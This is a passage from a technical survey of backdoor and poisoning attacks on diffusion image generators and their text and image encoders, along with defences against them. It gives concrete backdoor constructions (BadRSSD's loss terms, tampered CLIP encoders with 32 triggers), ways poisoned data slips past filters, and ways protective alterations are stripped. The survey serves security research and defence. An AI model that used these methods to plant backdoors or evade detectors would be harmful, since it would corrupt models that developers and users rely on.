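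For the black-and-white backdoor, similarity fell significantly more for prompts near the target than for the controls (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). For some black-and-white prompts, it fell by 0.10, about a third of the original score. The average change for the controls was close to zero, as it was for an encoder that Chen and Zhu fine-tuned on ordinary captions without a backdoor. For the dog backdoor, the groups did not differ significantly (t = 0.21, p = 0.83).

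The test treats the 120 prompts as independent, but they are 20 subjects with six near-synonyms each, so the p-value probably understates the true uncertainty. The paper also argues that the dog backdoor does harm in the worst cases. At the lowest 5 per cent, which is only six prompts, the similarity fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for controls, a small gap. At the lowest 1 per cent, the controls did slightly worse. On this evidence, the damage to dog prompts is limited to a modest drift in the vectors. The broader claim that styles are more fragile than objects is based on two styles and one object.

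### Why average scores hide the damage

A general test set contains few prompts near any one target. If one prompt in 200 asks for a black-and-white picture and the CLIP score for each of these prompts falls by 0.10, the average for the whole set falls by only 0.0005. The FID is just as insensitive to such a change.

Struppek and colleagues' own measures have this weakness. Their similarity of 0.98 on clean prompts is an average over 10,000 captions of everyday scenes, which could hide a group of badly affected prompts. Chen and Zhu contrast their own result with a small drop in CLIP similarity, from about 0.30 to 0.28, that they attribute to the earlier work. But the CLIP similarities that Struppek and colleagues report compare triggered pictures with the attacker's target, so they measure the attack's success, not its side effects. The criticism of averages still applies to the FID and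 the classifier's accuracy.

Chen and Zhu repeated the picture test with a textual inversion backdoor. The changes for black-and-white prompts and controls almost completely overlapped around zero, though a few prompts did worse. The encoder's output for prompts without the new token should be identical in both runs, so some other difference between the runs probably caused those exceptions. The comparison supports the idea that the drift comes from retraining the encoder's weights and that a backdoor can be added without it. Deleting the trigger does not repair the drift, because the changed weights remain.

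### Whether Nightshade belongs among encoder attacks

Chen and Zhu classify Nightshade as an encoder attack and report that it causes the same kind of drift. This is puzzling because the text encoder normally stays frozen when a diffusion model is trained on Nightshade's poisoned data. If the encoder is frozen, f_bd and f_clean are the same function, so the drift score is zero for every prompt, however badly the denoiser is damaged.

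In their replication, they trained the model with the usual diffusion loss on 100 mismatched pairs of cats and dogs from a collection of pet photographs. They do not specify which weights this training changed, but the drift scores they plot are above zero, highest for prompts that mention dogs, lower for cats and lowest for controls. If they calculated these scores with the formula above, the training must have changed the text encoder. Their limitations section also suggests this, because there they describe the attacks they study as changes to the text encoder's weights and leave attacks on the denoiser to later work.

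The replication also differs from Nightshade in that it used dirty-label poison instead of altered photographs. So the experiment can show that mislabelled pictures distort a text encoder when a developer trains it together with the rest of the model, which some fine-tuning programs allow, but not that Nightshade distorts a frozen encoder. The same experiment found a weaker match between prompts and pictures, but this isn't evidence of encoder damage because a changed denoiser could cause it alone. Nightshade's damage can also spread to related concepts without any change in the text vectors, since those concepts have similar vectors from the start.

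### A comparison with contrastive image encoders

Chen and Zhu examined Noisy Alignment, a 2025 attack on contrastive learning, to see whether drift occurs outside image generators. Contrastive learning trains an image encoder to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture and different vectors to different pictures. Noisy Alignment poisons the training pictures so that the encoder's vectors for images with a trigger move towards a fixed target.

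The target was the lorikeet, a kind of parrot. Chen and Zhu compared how a clean encoder and a poisoned one represented clean pictures of lorikeets, other birds and unrelated objects. Separately trained encoders can arrange the same pictures in differently rotated spaces, which means their vectors are not directly comparable, so Chen and Zhu first rotated one space to match the other as closely as possible on unrelated pictures.

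Other birds drifted slightly more than lorikeets, and both drifted more than the unrelated pictures. This agrees with the prediction that the target moves less than its neighbours. The Stable Diffusion experiments did not test that prediction directly. In a two-dimensional plot, the birds also formed a narrow line in the poisoned encoder instead of a broad cloud.

The rotation weakens this comparison because it was chosen to fit unrelated pictures, so those pictures would fit better than birds even if the poison had no effect. Repeating the measurement with two clean encoders trained from different random starting points would show how much of the difference comes from the method. The paper reports no such test, so the evidence for a common mechanism in text and image encoders is suggestive at most.

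### Aligning the internal code of a picture

A backdoor can also target the representations inside a diffusion model that has no text encoder. *BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies self-supervised diffusion models, which learn representations by removing noise from unlabelled pictures. Developers use these representations for other tasks, such as classification.

The model divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each with 768 colour values. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the patches vary most, reduces each patch to a code of 48 numbers. The program adds noise to the codes and converts them back into a noisy picture. A VAE encoder turns that picture into a latent, and a transformer predicts the clean latent.

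To poison a picture, the attacker puts a small patch of random noise in its lower right corner. If the picture's code is Zᴾ and the code of the attacker's target picture is Zᵀ, the attack changes the first to

Zᵃ = Zᴾ + (Zᵀ − Zᴾ) = Zᵀ

On poisoned pictures, the model then minimises 2 · L_PCA + 1.5 · L_image + 0.5 · L_disp. The terms are:

L_PCA = E [λₜ · Σⱼ wⱼ (Zᵃⱼ − Zᵀⱼ)² + 0.5 · ‖Zᵃₜ − Zᵀₜ‖²]

L_image = E ‖target picture − model's output‖²

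L_disp = log E exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² / τ)

L_PCA compares the two codes before and after adding noise. The weights λₜ and wⱼ reduce the influence of noisy steps and less important directions. L_image compares the output with the target picture. L_disp is lower when the model's internal features for two pictures, yᵢ and yⱼ, are far apart, with τ setting the scale. It spreads the features out so that poisoned pictures do not form a conspicuous cluster. Clean pictures keep their usual loss, which also includes L_disp.

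Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 94.7 per cent on celebrity faces in the standard experiment, with 5 per cent of the data poisoned. They count an output as a success if its structural similarity to the target exceeds a threshold, but they do not state the threshold. The table compares the results with those of two denoiser backdoors that they adapted to the same architecture.

| Attack | FID without the trigger | Squared error to the target |
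|---|---|---|
| BadRSSD | 38.5 | 0.121 |
| BadDiffusion | 47.3 | 0.173 |
| TrojDiff | 50.1 | 0.194 |

A squared error of 0.121 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35 per colour value, so the copies of the target are rough. With half of the data poisoned, the error falls to 0.03. The success rate fell to 62 per cent when the researchers removed L_PCA, and to 82 per cent when they removed L_image. Removing L_disp raised it slightly, to 95 per cent, but worsened the FID from 38.5 to 49.5.

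This account of the attack has a serious problem. Since Zᵃ equals Zᵀ by definition, the first part of L_PCA is always zero. The second part is also zero if both codes receive the same noise, and otherwise depends only on the difference in noise. Neither part depends on the model's weights, so L_PCA cannot train the model. The drop to 62 per cent suggests that the test without L_PCA also omitted the replacement of the code.

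The supplement states that the attack also replaces the code when someone uses the finished model. In that case, the transformer never receives the trigger, only a noisy version of the target picture, and it removes the noise as a clean model would. Wang and colleagues give no result for a clean model with the same replacement, so the high success rate does not establish that the backdoor is in the weights. The attack would require someone to run the attacker's preprocessing program, much as TrojDiff requires the attacker's sampler.

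This would also explain why the attack resisted three defences. One of them, Elijah, tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, it detected 82 per cent of BadDiffusion's backdoors but only 5 per cent of BadRSSD's. If the replacement happens outside the network, the network may contain no link between trigger and target for such a defence to find.

### Tampering with the image encoder

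Attacks on the image encoder's weights are much rarer than attacks on its inputs. *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) notes that most research on attacking VAEs manipulates the input picture or the latent. Its own attack also alters pictures to disrupt editing. In *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in the encoder weights of a latent diffusion model's VAE. This seems to be the only such backdoor, and it does not affect generation from text.

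A tampered image encoder could do more harm if a developer used it to train a new denoiser. Suppose the encoder mapped dog photographs to cat latents and the decoder was clean. The denoiser would learn to produce cat latents for the word "dog", and the decoder would turn them into cats, even though every photograph and caption in the dataset was correct. No published experiment appears to have tested this. If the encoder did this to every dog photograph, it would be easy to detect, because encoding and then decoding a photograph of a dog would return a cat. An attacker could avoid that check by changing only the latents of pictures that contain a trigger, but would then also have to get such pictures into the developer's dataset.

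### What a shared encoder changes

Many generators use the same few published encoders and leave them frozen, which protects the encoders from poisoned training pairs. The optimiser changes only the denoiser, so the text vector for "dog" stays the same no matter how many mislabelled dog images a developer collects. The poisoning damages only that developer's model and models derived from it.

Sharing an encoder also makes it a more valuable target. An attacker can test poisoned images on the encoder the victim will probably use, as Nightshade does. An attacker who persuades people to download a tampered encoder can also reach every system they build with it, without poisoning any of their datasets. Struppek and colleagues demonstrated this by putting an encoder with 32 backdoors, without further changes, into a program that searches LAION-5B for images. They entered the query "A boat on a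 lake, oil painting" 32 times, changing only the trigger character, and the search returned images close to the hidden target prompts.

Training a new denoiser on a tampered text encoder would probably not remove such a backdoor. The encoder gives a triggered prompt nearly the same vectors as the target prompt, so a denoiser that learns to generate the target will also generate it for the trigger. Replacing the encoder with the original would remove the backdoor if the new denoiser had not adapted to the tampered one.

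Freezing an encoder protects it only after its own training has finished. CLIP models learn from captioned images from the web, and poisoned images can corrupt them during this training, as Carlini and colleagues' experiment with LAION-400M showed.

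## Finding and cleaning poisoned images before training

A developer can check images and captions for poison before training the denoiser on them. Shan and colleagues tested five such checks against Nightshade, assuming that the developer knows how the attacker makes the poison and has the model the attacker used. They made 300 poisoned images for each targeted concept and ran the tests with LD-CC, a small model they trained from scratch, and SD-XL, an existing model they trained further.

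### Five filters tested on Nightshade

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned pairs that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned. Shan and colleagues report all their recall figures with the filter set to flag 10 per cent of clean pairs.

| Filter | What it looks for | Precision | Recall | Fall in attack success after filtering |
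|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Pairs whose noise a clean model predicts badly | 73% | 47% | Under 5% |
| Image-text alignment | Captions that do not fit their picture | 63% | 47% | Under 4% |
| Concept frequency | Words that suddenly become more common | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| New automatic captions | Nothing; replaces every caption | n/a | n/a | Under 6% |
| Gradient outliers | Pairs that would shift the weights in an unusual way | not reported | Under 32% | not reported |

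The alignment filter detected dirty-label poison with 89 per cent recall and 91 per cent precision. It discards a picture of a cat captioned "a brown dog", for example, because the image and caption have a low similarity score. Nightshade's altered photographs still look like dogs, and the filter missed more than half of them.

The filter flagged 47 per cent of the altered photographs, compared with about 10 per cent of clean ones. Shan and colleagues say that alignment models hardly detect the alterations, but that can't fully explain the difference. Either the alignment model does detect part of the alteration, or many of the photographs matched their captions poorly to begin with. The second is possible because the photographs came from the part of LAION-5B outside LAION-Aesthetic. Running the filter on the same photographs before alteration would show which explanation is right. Shan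 and colleagues also suggest that a developer could customise an alignment model to detect the poison, but they leave this to later work.

The frequency filter has difficulty distinguishing poisoning from ordinary variation in how often concepts appear. Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, compared the frequency of each concept, and repeated this ten times. On average, more than 19 per cent of concepts differed in frequency by over 30 per cent between two clean samples. When they added 300 poisoned images to LD-CC's training data, the frequency changed by less than 30 per cent for more than 91 per cent of the targeted concepts. A filter with a 30 per cent threshold would therefore flag about a fifth of clean concepts and miss about nine in ten poisoned ones.

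Looking for a sudden rise in how often captions mention a subject might work better on a small update. "Dog" appears in about 0.1 per cent of captions, so 100,000 clean pairs include roughly 100 that mention it, and 100 poisoned pairs would double that count. Random sampling would normally change it by only about 10 per cent. But the mix of subjects on the web also shifts with the news and with the countries whose sites a crawler visits. Shan and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle in practice.

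Replacing the captions fails because the captioning model, BLIP, usually captions an altered photograph of a dog as a dog, which restores the link the attacker wanted. Recaptioning should work well against dirty-label poison, since BLIP would caption a mislabeled cat as a cat.

For the gradient filter, Shan and colleagues computed how each image-caption pair would change the model's weights. They then used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data and flags whatever lies outside. Many clean pairs also fall outside because ordinary web images vary so much.

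Attack success falls only slightly in the table partly because the attacker used 300 poisoned pictures. A filter with 47 per cent recall leaves 159 of them, and Nightshade needs only about 100. If the attacker had put 100 pictures into the dataset, 53 would remain, and in the main tests 50 pictures gave success rates of 70 to 80 per cent. A filter multiplies the number of pictures the attacker has to supply by 1/(1 − recall). This factor is 1.9 for Nightshade and about 9 for dirty-label poison. Against a finished model, a dirty-label attack would therefore need roughly 6,800 pairs instead of 750.

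### Why most alarms are false

Precision depends on how common poison is in the data as well as on the filter. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pairs are Nightshade poison. The alignment filter flags 47 of them, along with 9,990 (10 per cent) of the 99,900 clean pairs. Its precision is 47/10,037, or about 0.5 per cent. A person reviewing every flagged pair would check more than 200 for each poisoned pair found.

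In general, if π is the share of poison in the data, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

This formula can also be used to estimate how much of the data in the published tests was poisoned. Out of 100 poisoned pairs, the alignment filter flags 47. If these are 63 per cent of all the pairs it flags, it also flags about 28 clean pairs. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, this means there are about 276 clean pairs for every 100 poisoned ones, so about 27 per cent of the test data was poisoned.

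| Filter and poison | Reported precision | Implied share of poison in the test | Precision with 100 poisoned pairs in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, Nightshade | 63% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Loss, Nightshade | 73% | 37% | 0.5% |
| Alignment, dirty-label | 91% | 53% | 0.9% |

The loss filter and the alignment filter have the same recall and the same false positive rate, so they would have the same precision on the same data. Their precisions differ, at 73 and 63 per cent, only because the proportion of poisoned images in the data differed. For the gradient filter, Shan and colleagues do state this proportion, 1 per cent, and the formula then gives a precision of at most about 3 per cent.

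Low precision matters less if a program discards everything it flags. The developer in the example loses a tenth of the clean data, which may be acceptable, since curators of web datasets already drop image-caption pairs that match badly. Shan and colleagues object that unusual images often have high loss, and that a model trained without them would do worse on unusual prompts.

The filter also looks more useful to the defender when its flags are counted separately for each concept. By the earlier estimate for a small update, 100,000 clean pairs contain about 164 pictures related to an average concept. If the attacker adds 100 poisoned pictures, the filter flags about 47 of them and 16 of the clean ones. That is 24 per cent of all pictures of the concept, compared with 10 per cent of the whole dataset. A developer who compared this share across concepts might identify the one under attack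 and inspect it closely. Shan and colleagues did not test this, and the share probably also varies a good deal between clean concepts.

### LightShed

None of the five filters is trained on examples of Nightshade's output, although Shan and colleagues assume that the developer can produce such examples. Nightshade and Glaze are free apps, so anyone can run a clean picture through them and have both the clean and the altered version. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used pictures made this way to train a network to recognise what the tools add.

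The network is an autoencoder, like the VAE of a latent diffusion model, but it is trained to estimate the alteration to a picture rather than reproduce the picture. The encoder learns to suppress what the picture shows, and the decoder learns to output the estimate, δ̂. For a picture of a dog treated with Nightshade, the output should be a faint texture with no dog in it, while an untreated picture should produce an almost blank output.

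LightShed then measures the Shannon entropy of that output:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of values in the output that equal k. A completely blank output has an entropy of zero, and a richly textured one has a high entropy. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, which examined the trained network in December 2025, gives the threshold as about 0.07. With logarithms to base 2, an output in which one value in a hundred differs from the rest already has an entropy of 0.08, so very little texture is enough to raise the alarm. If the entropy exceeds the threshold, LightShed treats the picture x as poisoned and subtracts the estimate:

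x_clean = x − δ̂

Writers also call the alterations "low-entropy", despite the apparent contradiction with the rule, because the alterations are more regular than the pictures that carry them. This regularity allows a network to learn them.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed flagged 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures and no clean ones. At those rates, it would find practically all of the 100 poisoned pairs in the example above without discarding anything else. They report that it also worked against Glaze and other tools, and found that one network could recognise pictures from several of them.

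A detector that flags none of 10,000 clean images in a test could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.03 per cent. At that rate, it would wrongly remove 30 images from a dataset of 100,000, which hardly matters. But it would remove 180,000 from a dataset of 600 million, which could easily exceed the number of poisoned images.

Another result suggests where false alarms might come from. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* added patterns to a clean reference picture and ran LightShed on the altered pictures. The patterns combined six kinds of noise with six masks, which varied the strength of the noise across the picture, and eight levels of opacity.

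| Pattern added | Average entropy of the output | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.418 | 77.1% |
| Gaussian noise, enlarged 2 times | 0.164 | 41.7% |
| Gaussian noise, enlarged 4 times | 0.002 | 0% |
| Glaze's alteration | 0.908 | 50.0% |
| Nightshade's alteration | 1.271 | 93.8% |
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 2.460 | 100% |

LightShed flagged most of the pictures that contained plain Gaussian noise, even though such noise doesn't protect images. It might also wrongly flag grainy photographs or noisy scans, but this needs testing because the artificial noise may have been stronger than anything in a normal photograph.

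The study presents the rows for Glaze and Nightshade as detection rates for ordinary protected pictures, and they would then contradict Foerster and colleagues' 99.98 per cent. The arithmetic points to something else. Six kinds of noise, six masks and eight levels make 288 combinations, the total the study gives, or 48 for each kind. The reported rates correspond to 24, 45 and 48 out of 48. LightShed therefore seems to have received the tools' alterations after a mask had weakened them unevenly. The figure of 50 per cent says little about how often it recognises a normal Glaze picture. (The study's text also describes Glaze's alteration as detected in nearly all cases, which its own table does not support.)

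### Why the alterations are recognisable

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations* compared how LightShed's network responded to nine pictures when they were clean, treated with Glaze, treated with Nightshade, and treated with both. The treated versions caused stronger responses, mostly in the second and third layers of the encoder, where a few channels reacted across large parts of the picture. The fourth and fifth layers hardly responded. Early and middle layers of such networks usually process texture, and deeper layers process larger structures, so this fits the idea that LightShed recognises a kind of texture and relies little on the picture's content.

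The study also compared pictures by their Fourier spectra, which describe a picture as a sum of waves with different spacings and directions. Random noise spreads over all directions, but the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade appeared to follow the directions already strong in the picture, such as those of its edges and shading. Nightshade also added more of the finest detail. According to the study, an autoencoder can more easily reconstruct changes that depend predictably on the picture.

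This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The study subtracted the logarithm of one picture's spectrum from that of the other instead of computing the spectrum of the alteration itself, so the picture's own directions would leave some trace in the difference whatever had been added. The maps meant to show where the alterations are concentrated have a similar problem. To make them, the researchers blacked out one patch of the clean picture at a time and measured the average difference between the result and the treated picture. In a bright patch, blacking out changes each pixel by perhaps 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the alteration changes it by a few hundredths. The maps therefore mostly record brightness, which explains why those for Glaze and Nightshade look nearly identical. Repeating both measurements with plain noise in place of the alterations would show how much of the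 pattern comes from the method.

LightShed's success is better evidence that the alterations have something in common. A likely reason is that every copy of the Nightshade app solves much the same optimisation problem, using the same feature extractor and a similar limit on visible change.

In the noise experiment, LightShed never flagged Gaussian noise enlarged four times, which consists of smooth blotches instead of fine grain, probably because nothing in its training looked similar. A new tool that alters images differently might also escape detection until someone ran it on clean images and retrained LightShed on the results.

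In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, a 2026 workshop version of the same study, Martin, Chan and Ma tried to design an alteration that is harder to detect. They varied it randomly from picture to picture and matched it to the content, putting fine noise on textured areas such as leaves and coarse noise on flat ones such as sky. LightShed detected it more often than Glaze's alteration and less often than Nightshade's. They conclude that distributing the noise more cleverly does not guarantee that it will avoid detection. They used the pattern only to probe the detector and did not test whether it would disturb the training of an image generator. A useful alteration has to both avoid detection and disturb training, which leaves its designer much less freedom.

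### Removing the alteration with another generator

Other cleaning methods can be used without knowing which tool altered the image. They rely on image generators, which have learned what clean pictures look like. DiffPure, originally a defence for image classifiers, adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise masks the alteration, and the model fills in plausible detail. More noise removes more of the alteration but also more of the original picture.

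IMPRESS, from 2023, searches for a picture that is close to the protected one and that an image encoder and decoder can reproduce accurately. An alteration that misleads the encoder tends to make the reproduction less accurate, so the search favors pictures without it. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations*, IMPRESS partly suppresses Glaze, but its practical value is disputed. In a 2023 response, Shan and three colleagues argued that IMPRESS works less well against carefully chosen protection settings.

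Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr presented noisy upscaling at ICLR 2025 in *Adversarial perturbations cannot reliably protect artists from generative AI*. The user adds Gaussian noise to the protected picture and passes it to an upscaling model trained to enlarge noisy pictures and remove their noise. According to the summary of their findings in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations*, human raters sometimes could not reliably tell the cleaned works from unprotected originals. Flat, evenly coloured pictures were easier to clean, while rough textures hid more of the alteration, so a cartoonist would get less protection than a painter with heavy brushwork.

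PDM-Pure cleans images with a diffusion model that works on pixels, because Xue and Chen found that such models hardly react to alterations designed for latent models. Its weakness is that it removes detail. In personalisation tests by Styborski and colleagues, it made the poison nearly harmless, but models trained on its output did much worse than models trained on untreated clean images.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, found that specialised methods are no longer necessary. They gave protected pictures to general image-to-image models with a prompt such as "Denoise the image". The models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3, FLUX, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because of GPT-4o's price, they used it only on some of the hardest pictures. They did not train the models further or adapt anything to the individual protection tools.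 A setting called strength, from 0 to 1, determines how much noise the open models add before they rebuild the picture.

Across eight case studies, this method removed several kinds of watermark, a protection against face deepfakes, and alterations meant to prevent style imitation. Newer and larger models did better. For pictures protected with Mist, a user study found that the results kept their quality, content and style, and were significantly better than LightShed's. Pleimling and colleagues report the best of eight prompts in each case, which makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it would be with a single prompt. None of the eight studies covers poisoning of a general model, so the results apply to Nightshade only by analogy.

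One proposed explanation for why latent models can clean poisoned images is that they compress a picture and so discard irrelevant detail. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that an image encoder can enlarge an alteration up to tenfold. A cleaner with the same encoder as the attacker's target would start from the same misleading latent. The noise added during cleaning probably matters more, and using encoders that the poisoning tools were not optimised against may also matter more.

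Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build alterations that survive their own method by including the cleaning model in the optimisation, but this failed for both protection schemes they tried. They suggest placing alterations in the low frequencies, meaning broad, smooth changes, which are also the kind that LightShed missed in the noise experiment. One watermark, VINE, already uses low frequencies and resisted the image-to-image models better, but cropping 0.7 per cent of the picture destroyed the watermark.

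### Learning from a few leaked pairs

*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts with an artist who protects everything she posts from now on, but a few of her older works are still online without protection, or visitors have photographed them in a gallery. Somebody who wants to copy her style downloads the same protection tool and runs it on those few works to get matching pairs of clean and protected pictures. They don't need to know how the tool works, because anyone can use it without proving that they own the picture.

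They train a diffusion bridge model on these pairs. A bridge model has a fixed image at each end, here the clean one at step 0 and its protected version at step T. It starts from the protected version rather than from pure noise, and learns to recover the clean one. It can then clean protected works whose originals it has never seen, as long as they resemble the ones in the pairs.

With few pairs, the model may simply memorise them. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues add noise to each protected picture x′, both in training and in use:

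G(x′) = √(1 − β) · x′ + √β · z

where z is Gaussian noise and β sets its strength. The model then has to remove the noise along with the protection and is less likely to latch on to accidental details.

Most of the measurements of BridgePure concern classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on clean images was 94 per cent accurate, and one of the nine protections tested reduced this to 14 per cent. With a limited number of pairs, BridgePure restored almost all of the lost accuracy. The researchers also tested it on Glaze and Mist, which protect art styles from imitation, and report that it preserves brushstrokes better than methods that add noise and then remove it. They did not test it on Nightshade.

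A developer facing Nightshade has an easier task than the copyist in this scenario. Nightshade poisons ordinary photographs, and clean photographs are plentiful, so the developer does not need a leak to get them. LightShed's training data also depends on this ready supply of clean photographs.

The remaining limit on cleaning a large dataset is compute. If a generator took one second to clean a picture, 600 million pictures would take about 167,000 GPU hours, more than the 150,000 that the first version of Stable Diffusion took to train. It would be more sensible for a developer to run a small detector on every picture and clean or discard only those it flags. Someone with twenty pictures by one painter could clean them all in 20 seconds at that speed.

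### Do the tools still protect artists?

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a deterrent. Artists can ask crawlers to stay away through opt-out lists or a website's robots.txt file, but compliance is voluntary and nobody outside a company can check it. A developer who ignores these requests and trains on enough poisoned pictures damages the model. Shan and colleagues see few remedies besides going back to an earlier version, because methods for making a model forget particular data do not work at this scale. Filters would have to process millions or billions of pictures.

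The Nightshade paper also considers what happens if detection becomes easy. It argues that if a developer recognises Nightshade images and leaves them out of training, the artist has achieved the original aim, because the poison then works as a "do-not-train" filter. By this argument, LightShed's 99.98 per cent detection figure would benefit artists.

The LightShed team writes in a public statement that Glaze and Nightshade "cannot reliably prevent AI models from training on" the images they are meant to protect. By then, the two tools had been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total, so many people could be relying on them. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) uses the stronger phrase "only a false sense of protection". Foerster told the University of Cambridge that creatives need to know "they are still at risk". Her co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi describes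 the work as a chance to develop better defences with artists. The team shares its code only on request and for research.

Pleimling and colleagues argue that an artist has only one chance to protect a picture, because copies of the published version stay in circulation. Anyone who wants to remove the protection can wait for a better model. An improved Nightshade would protect new uploads but not pictures that crawlers have already collected.

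Much of this dispute depends on what a developer does after detecting a protected picture. The do-not-train argument assumes that the developer discards it. But LightShed also removes the alteration, simply by subtracting its estimate of the alteration from the picture. Foerster and colleagues report that their method effectively removes the poison. If the cleaned picture is safe to train on, a developer who ignores robots.txt has no technical reason to respect Nightshade's mark either.

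Shan and colleagues claimed that filters miss most Nightshade pictures, which was true of the filters they tried but no longer holds. Their fallback argument is harder to dismiss for general models, because a company with hundreds of millions of pictures loses almost nothing by discarding a few thousand, and may prefer this to trusting a cleaning program to work on every one. Nightshade then deters the company from using those pictures only as long as it doubts the cleaning, and each successful test of a method like LightShed reduces that doubt.

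The argument fails for personalisation. Someone who wants to imitate a particular painter cannot discard her protected pictures and train on something else, so they will clean them. Glaze and Mist are meant for this situation, which is also where cleaning takes the least effort and has been tested most.

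## Detecting and repairing a poisoned model

Someone who downloads a finished model rarely has its training data, so they can't filter that data. They can still run the model and may be able to inspect or change its weights. Most defenses look for the trigger that activates a backdoor and then try to disable the backdoor. These methods do little against poison such as Nightshade, which needs no trigger.

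### Reconstructing a trigger hidden in the noise

Elijah (An, Chou and colleagues, AAAI 2024) and TERD (Mo, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2024) deal with backdoors triggered by a pattern in the starting noise, such as the eyeglasses in BadDiffusion. The defender has the model's weights but does not know the pattern.

Lin and colleagues, who ran both methods in their benchmark, describe Elijah as a search for a pattern that shifts the distribution of the noise and keeps it shifted while the model generates an image. BadDiffusion leaves such a trace because its denoiser adds about half of the trigger to its noise estimate. If the defender feeds in many samples of noise plus the true trigger at the first step, the random parts of the outputs average out and about half of the trigger remains. In simplified form, a search for the unknown pattern δ can therefore minimise

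‖E[ε_θ(ε + δ, T)] − δ/2‖²

where E is the average over noise samples ε. A blank pattern also gives a value near zero, so the search has to exclude it. A clean denoiser mostly returns its input at the first step, which would leave all of δ in the average instead of half, so no sizeable pattern should fit well.

If Elijah classifies the model as compromised, it fine-tunes the weights to reduce the shift that the reconstructed trigger causes and preserve normal output. In the benchmark, the search took 100 epochs, and fine-tuning took 11 for BadDiffusion, 50 for VillanDiffusion and 500 for TrojDiff. The table shows the results, calculated from the changes that Lin and colleagues report. A successful repair raises the error because the output no longer matches the attacker's target.

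| Attack | Error before | Error after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 0.36 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 0.16 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 0.11 | 19.7 | 31.4 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.2 | 18.9 |

Elijah seems to have removed BadDiffusion's backdoor completely, since the repaired model's error of 0.36 matches the unrepaired model's error with DDIM, a sampler on which this backdoor barely works. The repair was partial for VillanDiffusion and weak for TrojDiff, where it also made normal pictures much worse. With InviBackdoor, whose trigger is hard to see, the fine-tuning left the backdoor untouched but greatly improved normal pictures, so a defender who checked only the FID would have thought the repair had succeeded.

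TERD estimates the trigger from random noise and then refines the estimate by running several steps of the sampler. Lin and colleagues ran it for 3,000 iterations with 16 samples each. TERD then compares the distributions of normal noise and noise containing the reconstructed trigger, and can use the difference to check a whole model or a single input. In the benchmark, it correctly identified all triggered and clean inputs for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. The test did not include InviBackdoor.

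Perfect scores are plausible when the defender knows the trigger and the trigger is large. For an input x, the defender can compute

s(x) = (x · δ) / ‖δ‖

which measures how much of the pattern x contains. For normal noise, s has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For triggered noise, the mean is ‖δ‖, the length of the pattern. If BadDiffusion's grey box shifted each of its 588 colour values by 0.5, its length would be 12.1, and a cut-off halfway between the two means would practically never fail. A shift of 0.2 gives a length of 4.8 and an error rate of about 0.8 per cent in each direction.

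TooBad's trigger changes at most a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, each by no more than 0.15, so its Euclidean length cannot exceed 3.7. Even a defender who knew the trigger exactly would misjudge about 3 per cent of inputs. In practice the defender has to find the trigger first, and the three reconstruction methods Truong and Le tried on TooBad did not detect it.

### Cross-attention maps that become alike

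A trigger in the prompt does not shift the starting noise, so detectors for text-to-image models examine what happens during generation. T2IShield (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, ECCV 2024), which needs access to the model's cross-attention layers, averages each prompt token's cross-attention map over all the generation steps. In an ordinary prompt such as "a dog sitting on the sofa", the maps for "dog" and "sofa" highlight different regions. A trigger may make the maps of different tokens almost the same, an effect called the assimilation phenomenon. A detector can measure how far the maps lie from their average and flag the prompt if the distance is below a threshold.

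The phenomenon makes sense for a trigger that produces one fixed picture, because the other words no longer control any part of the image. Lin and colleagues observed it in the text version of VillanDiffusion but not in EvilEdit. In EvilEdit, the rest of the prompt still affects the image, so "sofa" keeps its own region and the maps remain distinct.

Tests in *Backdoor Sentinel* show this limit. The 2026 study, which proposes a rival detector called TNC-Detect, used 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts for each attack, so guessing would be right half the time. T2IShield comes in two versions, FTT and CDA. UFID alters the prompt slightly and measures how much the pictures vary. NaviT2I masks words and measures how the activity of the denoiser's neurons changes at the first step. The table gives the share of prompts each detector judged correctly on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

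| Detector | Patch, one-token trigger | Patch, sentence trigger | EvilEdit | DreamBooth | VillanDiffusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield (FTT) | 52% | 50% | 51% | 53% | 64% | 54% |
| T2IShield (CDA) | 51% | 51% | 49% | 59% | 72% | 57% |
| UFID | 51% | 59% | 54% | 67% | 92% | 65% |
| NaviT2I | 91% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 94% | 75% |
| TNC-Detect | 94% | 91% | 74% | 75% | 96% | 86% |

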